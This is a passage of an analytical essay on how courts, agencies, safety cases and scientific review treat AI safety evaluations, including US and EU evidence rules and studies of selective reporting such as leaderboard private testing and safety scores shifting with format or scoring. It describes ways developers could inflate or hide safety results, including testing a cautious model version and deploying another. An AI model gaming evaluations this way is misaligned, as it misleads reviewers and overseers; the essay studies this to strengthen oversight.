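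Some contracts could include an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings altogether. Charnock and colleagues say such a clause might persuade more developers to take part, but they ultimately want guarantees that developers cannot block publication.

An exit clause does less damage if the evaluator can still announce the assessment's purpose and dates. Readers then know that the developer has seen findings it did not want to publish. In the earlier model of voluntary disclosure, that knowledge removes the doubt that lets developers hide bad scores, so sceptical readers can assume the worst. But readers must also know that the evaluator was due to publish a report, so the contract's terms on what the evaluator will publish should be public before the assessment starts.

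The findings also have to reach someone who can act on them. METR's public account of its work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for escalating a serious problem that the company refused to fix. Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board. They also want evaluators to be able to go to a government body if the board fails to act on a particularly serious concern.

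## How rules of admissible evidence differ from scientific assessment

If a company ignores an evaluator's warning and someone gets hurt, a court may have to decide how to treat the warning as evidence. In American courts, a judge first decides whether the jury may consider the evidence at all (admissibility), and the jury then decides how much it counts (weight). A scientist would normally go straight to assessing weight.

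### Admissibility and weight

Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply in US federal courts, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Any likelihood ratio other than 1 is enough. Relevant evidence is admissible unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule excludes it, so courts start from something like the principle of total evidence, but with many exceptions. For example, Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger that it will mislead the jury, cause unfair prejudice or waste time substantially outweighs its value as proof.

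Courts filter evidence mainly because of juries. Jurors usually have no training in statistics, and they give no reasons for their verdict, so nobody can check whether they gave a weak study too much weight. An official who must give written reasons is easier to correct. Judges who decide cases without a jury tend to filter evidence less strictly, partly because they have to see it anyway to decide whether to admit it.

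The side offering evidence normally has to show that the conditions for admitting it are more likely than not to be met. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, notes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the Supreme Court confirmed this standard in 1987 but that the general rule on admissibility still doesn't mention it. The committee now wants to add it to the rule.

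### Daubert and Rule 702

The leading case on scientific evidence is the Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993). Two families claimed that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, had caused their children's birth defects. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which found that the drug caused such defects. The families' experts relied on animal and test-tube studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the published human data. The lower courts in effect applied a publication requirement, rejecting the reanalysis in part because it was unpublished and had not been peer-reviewed.

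The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that publication is relevant but not indispensable, because publication does not guarantee reliability and some sound work is too new, too specific or of too little general interest for a journal. Publication still counts in favour of a study, since other scientists are more likely to find its mistakes. The Court gave judges five factors to consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has
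- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it

Judges can use these factors flexibly and are supposed to examine the expert's method, not whether the conclusion is right. Some federal courts previously used only the last factor, general acceptance, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Supreme Court’s Trilogy on Admissibility of Expert Testimony*. A new method of testing AI safeguards might do badly on general acceptance but well on the other factors if it had a written protocol and a measured error rate.

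The families still lost when the case returned to the appeals court in 1995. The judges asked whether the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit. If not, the experts needed other objective evidence that their methods were sound. This test is a crude protection against selection, because nobody can tailor a study to a lawsuit that does not exist yet. It works poorly for AI evaluations, because a developer usually tests its model before any lawsuit but may already have a strong interest in a good result.

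The later cases in the trilogy extended the judge's role. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs. The Court examined the studies his experts relied on one at a time, found that none adequately supported their conclusion, and upheld the exclusion of their testimony. Justice Stevens objected that scientists can reasonably draw a conclusion from all the available studies together, as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risks.

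In the earlier example, ten weak user reports added up to strong evidence of danger, but a court that considered each report alone might exclude all ten. Stevens seems right about the logic, although a judge may reasonably doubt that ten weak studies are independent.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended judges' duty to check the reliability of scientific testimony to cover technical experts and those who rely on experience. A professional red-teamer who testified that a model's safeguards were unusually weak would therefore have to explain how their experience supported that opinion.

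Rule 702 now contains the main conditions for expert testimony. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, the methods must be reliable, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the side offering the expert to show the court that these conditions are more likely than not met. Furman explains that many courts had treated them as questions of weight, so a judge who thought the data looked thin might still have left the problem to the jury.

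The amendment does not require the expert's conclusion to be more likely than not true. Two experts can use reliable methods and reach opposite conclusions, and the jury may hear both.

Under Rule 702, judges can exclude an expert who uses evidence selectively, although the rule does not require preregistration. In 2017, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a statistician who had linked the antidepressant Zoloft to heart defects in babies, largely because he had applied his methods inconsistently. The judges could detect the inconsistency because they had access to his data and calculations.

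American litigation also has discovery, in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. This resembles giving a reviewer a complete file, except that the reviewer is an opponent looking for omissions. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) gives two examples. In a climate case against Shell, a magistrate judge ordered the claimants to disclose the AI prompts that their expert, Naomi Oreskes, had used to narrow down material, though the order is on hold while another judge reviews it. In a Texas case about a factory explosion, an engineer testifying for 3M had to explain some 350 pages of ChatGPT history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury assigned 3M 30% of the fault, but juries don't give reasons, so it is hard to say how much the chat history affected the verdict.

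### Excluding evidence for reasons other than truth

Rule 702 is meant to keep out unreliable evidence. Other rules exclude evidence that may be reliable and important, because lawmakers or judges want to protect something else.

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it because the opposing side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. An evaluator's written report is therefore hearsay if a party offers it to prove its findings, even if the evaluator is competent. The party may have to call the evaluator as a witness.

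One of the many exceptions to the hearsay rule covers public records, including factual findings from an investigation that a public body had legal authority to conduct. These findings are admissible in civil cases unless the opposing side shows that they are untrustworthy. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the Supreme Court held that they can include conclusions and opinions, such as a Navy investigator's view of why a training aircraft had crashed. Findings from a federal agency's investigation of an AI accident might qualify. A report by a private evaluator such as METR would need a different basis for admission, even if it was more thorough.

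Experts can also rely on hearsay if others in their field would reasonably do so. They usually cannot repeat the hearsay to the jury, so jurors may hear a conclusion without all the evidence for it. Criminal defendants have a constitutional right to confront witnesses against them. Furman reports that courts disagree about whether a 2024 Supreme Court decision stops a prosecution expert from relying on another analyst's laboratory report at all.

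Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. Its aim is to let people speak honestly to their lawyers, so it covers damaging admissions, which are often excellent evidence. It protects the communication but not the underlying facts. A company that emails its lawyer for advice about a dangerous model can withhold the email, but an engineer would still have to answer questions about how the model behaves.

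A separate rule protects documents prepared for expected litigation, but less strongly than attorney-client privilege. Companies therefore have a reason to arrange risky tests through their lawyers, though the Capital One ruling shows that this can fail to protect the results from disclosure. In EU competition investigations, communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged, so a company would at least need to use outside lawyers.

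Rule 407 stops a claimant from using a repair made after an injury to prove that the product was defective or the company was negligent. This removes a financial reason to leave a danger in place. Suppose a developer faces 100 claims of $1 million each, and telling juries that it later fixed its model would raise the claimants' chance of winning from 40% to 50%. Without the rule, the fix would add $10 million to the developer's expected damages.

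A court may still admit evidence of the repair for another purpose, for instance if the company denies that a safer design was possible. Several appeals courts have also held that Rule 407 covers only the repair, not the company's internal investigation of the accident. A company that investigates an accident thoroughly may therefore create evidence against itself.

**Accident investigations.** Congress barred parties in civil damages cases from using the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on aircraft crashes and other transport accidents. Under the Board's regulations, the bar covers its analysis and finding of probable cause but not its investigators' factual reports. A claimant can therefore use the measurements from a wrecked aircraft but needs another expert to explain why it crashed.

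The Board is supposed to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, and the bar helps keep it out of lawsuits. The same arrangement might encourage AI companies to speak more openly to investigators. But it also means the jury may not hear the best available explanation of an accident, even though the Board publishes that explanation on its website.

Scientists would have no reason to disregard any of this evidence. A repair can suggest that the earlier version was dangerous, and an accident report is just as accurate after someone sues. These rules are meant to encourage repairs or candour, even though they make some verdicts less accurate. The reasoning resembles the argument that regulators should consider what evidence a rule will cause companies to produce, except that here the benefits mostly go to people outside the case.

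### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers human experts, including those who use AI to reach their conclusions, but it does not clearly cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. Furman gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system but doesn't know how it works. Hearsay rules probably don't solve this problem, since nobody can cross-examine the system.

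In May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment. The draft applied Rule 702's reliability conditions to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert when the same conclusion would count as expert testimony from a person. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *May 7, 2026 Meeting* (2026).

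Many lawyers disliked proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. The American Bar Association thought it redundant because existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis, as Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports. Testimony in U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) suggested that nobody was likely to risk offering complex AI evidence without an expert. The American Association for Justice found the rule too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argued that the wording would let in more unreliable testimony.

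Furman writes that two of the rule's supporters, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. If they are right, the objection that nobody would do this is not very persuasive.

The committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence, requires reasonable notice to the other side, and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. Under a proposed note, judges should consider whether someone validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it deletes, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party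 have access to it.

This would be useful for judging AI evaluations, many of which use one model to grade another's answers. A claimant who offered an AI grader's finding that 12% of a chatbot's answers were harmful would probably have to show that the grader was reliable. A transcript of the answers would be different because it shows what the chatbot wrote, without relying on a machine's expert opinion.

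The revised text does not require anyone to disclose every validation study. A vendor could run five studies and offer only the one with the lowest error rate. The opposing party might discover the other four, but a criminal defendant with an overworked lawyer and limited access to the vendor's records probably wouldn't.

In June 2026, the Standing Committee, which oversees the drafting committees, left the rule for further study. The experts met the drafting committee in Boston on 15 October. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The revised definition doesn't seem to solve this problem. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which could include fairly simple programs.

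Participants at the Boston meeting also discussed a separate rule on deepfakes, convincing fake recordings or images made with AI. Experts from OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes are becoming harder to detect, but only 15 of 931 judges who answered a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge. By early November, Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

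### Agencies and European courts

American agencies have no juries to protect and can generally consider evidence that a court would exclude. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency holding a formal hearing may receive any oral or documentary evidence, including hearsay, though it should leave out irrelevant or unduly repetitious material. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the Supreme Court held that written reports by doctors who had not testified could support a decision to refuse disability benefits. The applicant could have required the doctors to attend but had not.

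After a formal hearing, an agency must give its findings and reasons on every important issue and base its order on reliable and substantial evidence. Most rulemaking is less formal, but the agency must still respond to significant comments and explain its decision. A court can set the decision aside if the agency ignores an important part of the problem or reaches a conclusion that contradicts the evidence. Courts usually defer to agencies on technical matters, so court review catches bad explanations more reliably than bad judgements.

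Rulemaking includes a partial publication requirement. Courts have held that an agency must let the public comment on the technical studies it relies on. In 2008, a federal appeals court ruled against the Federal Communications Commission, which had relied on its staff's studies of radio interference but published them with passages removed. The court held that the Commission could not publish only the parts of a study that supported its position.

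An agency that wanted to base a general rule on a company's confidential test might have to publish the important findings, find other evidence or defend its secrecy in court. Agencies can protect trade secrets, but they must also give the public a chance to comment, and people can't comment meaningfully on evidence they haven't seen. This duty limits how an agency can use unpublished evidence but doesn't make it worthless. The US Environmental Protection Agency's short-lived 2021 science rule would have gone further by giving preference to studies whose data were available.

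In the EU, courts and the European Commission generally follow the principle of free assessment, under which they judge evidence mainly by its reliability. In 2016, the EU's General Court let the Commission use secret recordings of phone calls in a case against a cartel of shrimp traders. One of the traders had made the recordings, and the Commission found them during a lawful inspection. The court considered whether using the recordings was fair to the companies, but it did not exclude the recordings just because the trader might have made them illegally.

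Free assessment still has limits. The Commission must examine the relevant facts carefully and impartially, let the company see the file and respond, and give reasons. If the AI Office received an unpublished test showing that a model was dangerous, it could probably consider the test without much difficulty. Deciding how much of the test to show the company would be harder if disclosure might expose a whistleblower or ruin a secret set of questions.

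### The EU Product Liability Directive

An injured person usually doesn't have the developer's test results. The EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is meant to address this in private lawsuits. It applies to products, including software such as AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered a type of damage the Directive covers, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the company was careless.

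A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable way, which should make it harder to hide an unfavorable test result in long logs. Companies can seek evidence from claimants too.

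This is a major change for countries whose courts give claimants little help in obtaining documents. It is still narrower than American discovery, because the claimant must first show that the claim is plausible.

The court must presume that the product is defective in any of three situations:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court ordered it to disclose
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage
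- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable or ordinary use

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. A further presumption applies if claimants face excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its effects, especially because of technical complexity, and can show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

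The first presumption discourages silence, as in the earlier model of voluntary disclosure, but it works only if the court knows that the evidence exists. Suppose a claimant has an 80% chance of winning if the company discloses a damaging report, a 30% chance if the company withholds it undetected, and a 90% chance if the court discovers that the company withheld it. If q is the probability of discovery, withholding the report gives the claimant a 0.3 + 0.6q chance of winning. A company that cared only about this case would do better to withhold the report if q was below about 83%. Other penalties for concealment would lower that threshold. A public list of evaluations would make concealment less attractive by raising q.

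The Directive also treats later improvements differently from Rule 407. A court cannot find a product defective only because a better version or an update came out later, but the Directive does not stop the court from hearing about the update. A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That would be difficult to show if the company's own testers had found the defect before release.

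### One red-team report in four settings

Suppose an outside team attacks a health chatbot for three weeks before its release. In 12 of 400 long conversations, the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common painkiller. The team did not preregister its work, and its contract keeps the report confidential. The company releases the chatbot anyway. Two months later, a user takes a similar dose and suffers liver damage. The company changes the model, and the user sues.

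In a US court, the user could probably obtain the report through discovery. The company might claim privilege if its lawyers had commissioned the test, but the claim would not be very convincing if every release included such a test.

The judge would then consider each use of the report separately. The user could offer it to show that the company knew about the danger. This would not raise a hearsay problem, because the user would only be showing that the company had received a warning. The user would have more difficulty using the report to prove that the chatbot gives dangerous advice. If employees had written it as part of their jobs, it would normally count as the company's own statement, which the user could use against the company. Since contractors wrote it, the user might have to call them as witnesses.

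The transcripts would be easier to use if someone could show they were genuine. But Rule 702 would probably bar a team member from testifying that the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 3% of ordinary conversations, because the team was looking for failures. Rule 407 would bar the later change to the model as proof of a defect, but it would not cover the report, which came before the injury.

If the report had found no problems, the company would normally need a witness whom the user's lawyer could cross-examine, rather than just giving the report to the jury. A company's own statements are admissible against it but are generally hearsay when it offers them in its favour. Similarly, the one-sided rule discussed earlier accepts warnings from any source but sets stricter conditions for reassurance.

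A US agency could read the whole report, consider the company's change to the model, and ask its own staff to repeat the conversations. It would have to let the company respond before imposing a penalty in a formal hearing. The agency would probably not accept the 3% figure either, but it could cite the 12 failures to justify further tests. Its biggest problem might be finding out about the report, since it has no injured claimant searching the company's files. If the company had no duty to submit the report, the agency would need a tip-off or the legal power to demand it.

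In a safety case, a single genuine transcript would refute the claim that the safeguards always prevent dangerous dosing advice. The developer would have to fix the problem, make a weaker claim or justify the remaining risk. The later change to the model, which the court excluded, would be among the most important evidence. A reviewer would want to know whether it worked on new conversations, not only the 12 that had already failed.

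Scientific reviewers would not have to reach a final conclusion by Friday. They would ask for the prompts, the exact model version and the scoring rules. From 12 failures in 400 conversations, they could calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%, but this would estimate the failure rate under the team's attacks, not in ordinary use. A journal might ask for a preregistered replication. Someone reviewing all the research on medical chatbots should try to find the unpublished report and assess its quality, because leaving it out could bias the review.

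These settings also require different levels of confidence. Suppose everyone agrees there is a 60% chance that the chatbot is defective. That would be enough for the claimant to win on this issue in a civil court, where the threshold is just over 50%. It would also be far above the 2% threshold for release in the earlier example. A scientist would probably say the question was still open. All three conclusions could be right because they concern different decisions.

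In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court wrote that evidence rules exist to resolve legal disputes, not to seek "cosmic understanding". A court has to decide a case even if better evidence might arrive next year.

| | US civil court | US agency | Safety case | Scientific review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle a dispute between parties | Carry out a statute by permitting, restricting or penalising something | Decide whether a system is safe enough for a stated use | Find out what is true |
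| Deadline | The court's timetable, after a claim filed within the legal time limit | Sometimes a date in a statute | Usually the planned release date | Usually none |
| Burden of proof | Normally on the claimant, who must show that the claim is more likely than not true | In a formal hearing, on whoever proposes the order, unless a statute says otherwise | On the developer, to an agreed level of confidence | On whoever makes the claim, to the standard of the field |
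| Who selects the evidence | The parties, who can demand each other's documents, and then the judge | The agency, the parties and members of the public who comment | The developer, followed by reviewers who look for gaps | Researchers, followed by reviewers who look for missing studies |
| Reasons for exclusion | Irrelevance, unreliable methods, hearsay, unfair prejudice, privilege, encouraging repairs | Irrelevance, repetition, privilege | Irrelevance, with weak evidence given less weight | Irrelevance or methods too poor to be informative |
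| Can the finding be reopened? | Rarely after appeals, and normally within a year for new evidence | Often, if the agency explains the change and the statute allows it | Yes, and the developer should do so when the system or the evidence changes | Yes, at any time |

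## How much selective reporting there is in AI evaluations and audits

The red-team report on the chatbot could influence a lawsuit, an agency or a safety case only if someone outside the company learned of it. How often companies withhold such results also affects which evidence rule makes sense. In the earlier example, a reviewer did better by ignoring every unregistered pass if developers had selected more than roughly one in ten of them. If the real share is one in a hundred, a selection requirement would mostly exclude honest results.

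There is no good estimate of how common selective reporting is in AI safety testing. To prove it, an outsider has to show that a result existed, that the company withheld it, and that it did so because of what the result showed. Most research on AI reporting establishes only that something is missing from public documents. The company could have hidden a bad result, but it could also have never run the test, thought the details too dangerous to publish, or not bothered to write them up.

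### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence of withheld results comes from Chatbot Arena, where Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta. These versions competed in public votes, so the researchers could sample the contests and ask the anonymous models who had trained them. Outside researchers cannot do the same for tests that a company runs on its own servers.

How much private testing inflates a score depends on why the versions score differently. If all 27 versions are equally good and luck in the voting gives each score a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. The site's operators responded to the criticism by saying that new votes after a release correct this kind of error, which is reasonable as long as people keep voting.

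If the versions also differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best score will be about 41 points above the average, and about 39 of those points will reflect real quality. A company that releases the highest-scoring version has done ordinary product development, and the published score is roughly right.

A leaderboard score is misleading if the company releases a different version of the model from the one tested. Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena in April 2025, but it was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a customised model. A developer could mislead a safety reviewer in the same way by testing an unusually cautious version and deploying another.

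This case shows that large AI companies sometimes publish only their best scores when a test affects their reputation, but not how they treat safety results. Companies may have more to gain from hiding a dangerous result than a mediocre ranking, but they also face more legal risk if someone finds out.

### Results before and after safeguards

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, checked whether six developers had published safety results from both before and after adding safeguards to their models, most of which came out in 2024 (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*).

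| Developer and model | Results before safeguards | Results after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes, with scores | Yes, with scores |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed set thresholds | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, but without refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | No | A cursory test of harmful requests |
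| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

Only OpenAI clearly reported both. Meta summarised its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in one sentence, stating that it had not detected a meaningful increase in malicious users' capabilities. Readers could not tell whether the tested model had safeguards. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the model still refused some requests, so those scores may have understated what it could do.

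The missing half was particularly important for Gemini 1.5. Google let customers train the model further on data they chose, and Bowen and colleagues say this made it trivial to remove the safeguards. A test of the model with its safeguards in place is weak evidence of what such a customer could do with it.

Differences in habit and access could explain most of the gaps in the table, which don't look much like a coordinated effort to hide bad news. A company trying to seem safe would normally leave out the results from before it added safeguards, as Google did. Anthropic instead left out the results with safeguards, which would probably have been more reassuring. Independent evaluators such as METR also tested mainly the versions with safeguards, possibly because companies did not give them access to the others.

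The review is also small and fairly old. It covers only public documents, so a company with a gap in the table may have given the missing results to a government. Signatories of the European Code must now cover both stages in their reports to the AI Office.

### Three reports on chemical and biological risk

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three model reports from spring 2025 in more detail: those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the reports with STREAM, a checklist they had helped write for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological risk.

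Two of the three reviewers graded most of the tests independently, and all three then discussed their disagreements. They also sent the grades to the companies for comment. The companies had published their reports before STREAM came out, so they could not have been trying to follow it.

Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met at all. For any single test, the Claude report met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria, counting those it met only partly, and the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19. The researchers chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so typical reports were probably worse.

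No report met the criterion of stating both what results would have disproved the company's conclusions and whether the company had registered those conditions in advance. None included a sample question or a full description of how testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities.

Some of the gaps changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI tested o3 on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems with laboratory procedures. Models had to pick a single correct answer to each question, and both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. The test's creators, SecureBio, later had both models pick every correct answer, which is harder. o3 then scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a gain of nine percentage points that did not show up in OpenAI's results.

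SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI released the report, so OpenAI may have chosen the easier format without realising that it made the two models look equally capable.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts from other sources. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests, and the differences on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error. The comparison was a little unfair to the experts, who had taken the harder version of the virology test. But readers of Google's report could not easily have seen that the model performed at around expert level.

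The checklist covers only the tests that appear in a report. It does not require companies to list the tests they ran but left out, so a company that published ten of its forty evaluations could satisfy every item.

### The wider public record

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled a much larger database. By June 2026, it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results came from 30 organisations, including developers and independent testers.

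For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Errors and selective reporting are hard to detect without a second score for comparison. The single source was not always the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of the pairs for agentic benchmarks, which test models on tasks with several steps, but only 0.8% of those for safety benchmarks.

The 0.8% figure is less comforting than it seems, because the database contains results that software can collect or people contribute. It probably misses many of the private safety tests that companies describe only in their own reports. An AI model also categorized the benchmarks by name alone, though people then checked its work.

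When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores often disagreed. Reuel and colleagues counted a disagreement if scores differed by more than 5% of the measure's full range, and found disagreements in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). They also report disagreements in 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairs that more than one party had reported. This figure is probably so much lower because most of those pairs had no scores on the same measure to compare. The 51.9% figure is a better guide to how often comparable scores disagree, but it covers a tiny part of the database.

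Selective reporting could cause reported scores for the same model and test to disagree, but so could differences in prompts, settings or scoring. Scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Scores for QwQ-32B on a general knowledge test ranged from 12.0% to 76.4%, a gap so large that it looks more like a technical failure than an attempt to flatter the model. The same 5% threshold applies to short and long tests, so two different answers on a 30-question test are enough to exceed it. The software that matched benchmark names was right only 77.4% of the time in a sample, so some of the disagreements may be between scores on different tests.

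If developers often picked their best runs, their scores would tend to be higher than those of independent testers. The 51.9% figure counts disagreements in both directions, so it cannot show whether developers' scores tend to be higher.

In the database, 96.5% of results also lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Among 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider reported, the outsiders' records included 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers' records included none. Outsiders using standard testing software may record the settings automatically, so this difference is weak evidence that developers are hiding them.

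Academic researchers leave out similar details. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) examined 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 about systems that use language models in several steps. It found that 75% did not provide the controls for randomness needed to repeat the results, and 61% did not provide records of the intermediate steps. Most academics do not need a regulator's approval for a product, so their omissions suggest that much of the missing detail in company reports is due to carelessness or weak standards.

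### The empty preregistration field

The database's field for a link to a preregistration is empty for every benchmark. People debating selection requirements could easily mistake this for proof that nobody preregisters AI evaluations.

The sources that feed the database have no such field. Reuel and colleagues also chose to let other systems record commitments made before a test, and they hope to link to those systems later. The field would therefore be empty even if every developer preregistered every test, unless someone added the links separately. Some AI evaluations have been preregistered, including the main experiment in *Safety Under Scaffolding*.

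The finding that the typical benchmark has only 10.7% of its documentation has a similar problem. It mostly reflects which benchmarks had a descriptive card, so it is a poor measure of how well people document their tests. The software had produced cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and many of the fields depend on the card. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% for completeness and the rest 11%.

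Preregistration is probably rare in AI safety testing. The evidence is mainly the opinions of researchers in the field and the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined, so nobody can reliably estimate how rare it is.

### How much a developer could gain by choosing

It is useful to know how much developers could gain by selecting results, even without evidence that they do. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, by David Gringras, provides some of the best figures. Gringras collected about 60,000 scored responses from six leading models on four safety benchmarks, then ran a smaller experiment in which five models answered the same questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats.

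| Benchmark | Multiple-choice score | Open-ended score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to telling users what they want to hear | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |

A developer that wanted higher safety scores could have chosen the open-ended format for all three. The format could also change which model came first. On 70 questions about telling users what they want to hear, GPT-5.2 did best in the multiple-choice format, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the open-ended format, Opus scored 75.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%. By reporting only one format, OpenAI and Anthropic could each have published an accurate comparison in which its own model scored higher.

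A program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while an AI judge graded the open-ended ones, so the differences in the table combine the effects of format and scoring. This matters little for selective reporting, because a developer can choose both the format and the scoring method.

The choice of scoring method alone can greatly change an evaluation's results. Gringras compared an AI judge with a simpler program that looked for words typical of refusals. Four of his five exploratory findings would have been false, reversed or exaggerated if he had relied on the program. The measured rate of information leakage was 39.3% with the program but 4.4% with the judge, and an apparent 14.2-point drop in one of DeepSeek's scores became a 3.6-point rise with the judge.

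An earlier version of the paper used the simpler program, although the preregistered plan specified an AI judge. Gringras later returned to the plan and disclosed the change, so preregistration corrected what appears to have been an honest mistake. Without a plan, readers would have had little reason to question the first choice.

Other findings held under different analysis choices. One common way of deploying models splits a question into parts and gives each part to a separate copy of the model. This lowered the average safety score from 75.9% to 68.6%, partly because the copies often did not see the answer options. Gringras reanalysed the data with 18 combinations of models, benchmarks and rules for unreadable answers, and the safety score fell in every one. A developer could still have avoided reporting the fall by testing the model only without splitting the questions.

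These results may not apply to the most serious risks, because the experiments did not cover weapons, cyberattacks or deliberate deception by models. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, though the average score still fell when he excluded that model. His work shows that ordinary choices can move a safety score by several points or more, but not that any company has made those choices to look good.

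### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of a publication requirement for AI audits. Since July 2023, it has required employers in the city that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13.

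The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. If an employer decides that its managers give other factors at least as much weight as the tool's output, it does not need to post anything. An employer without an audit might be using no tool, using one that the law does not cover, or ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell these cases apart.

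The audits that employers did post were mostly favourable, and nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, for example, the ratio for women is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 is a traditional warning sign of discrimination in American employment law.

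Selective posting would produce this pattern. An employer that received a ratio of 0.7 could decide that the law didn't cover its tool and keep the audit private, rather than publish evidence that rejected applicants might use in court. But the pattern would also appear if most tools were fairly even-handed, or if employers stopped using those that failed, which would mean the law was working well.

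The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had relied heavily on complaints but had received only two in about two years. Applicants often can't tell that an employer used a tool, so few would know to complain.

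### Medical AI products

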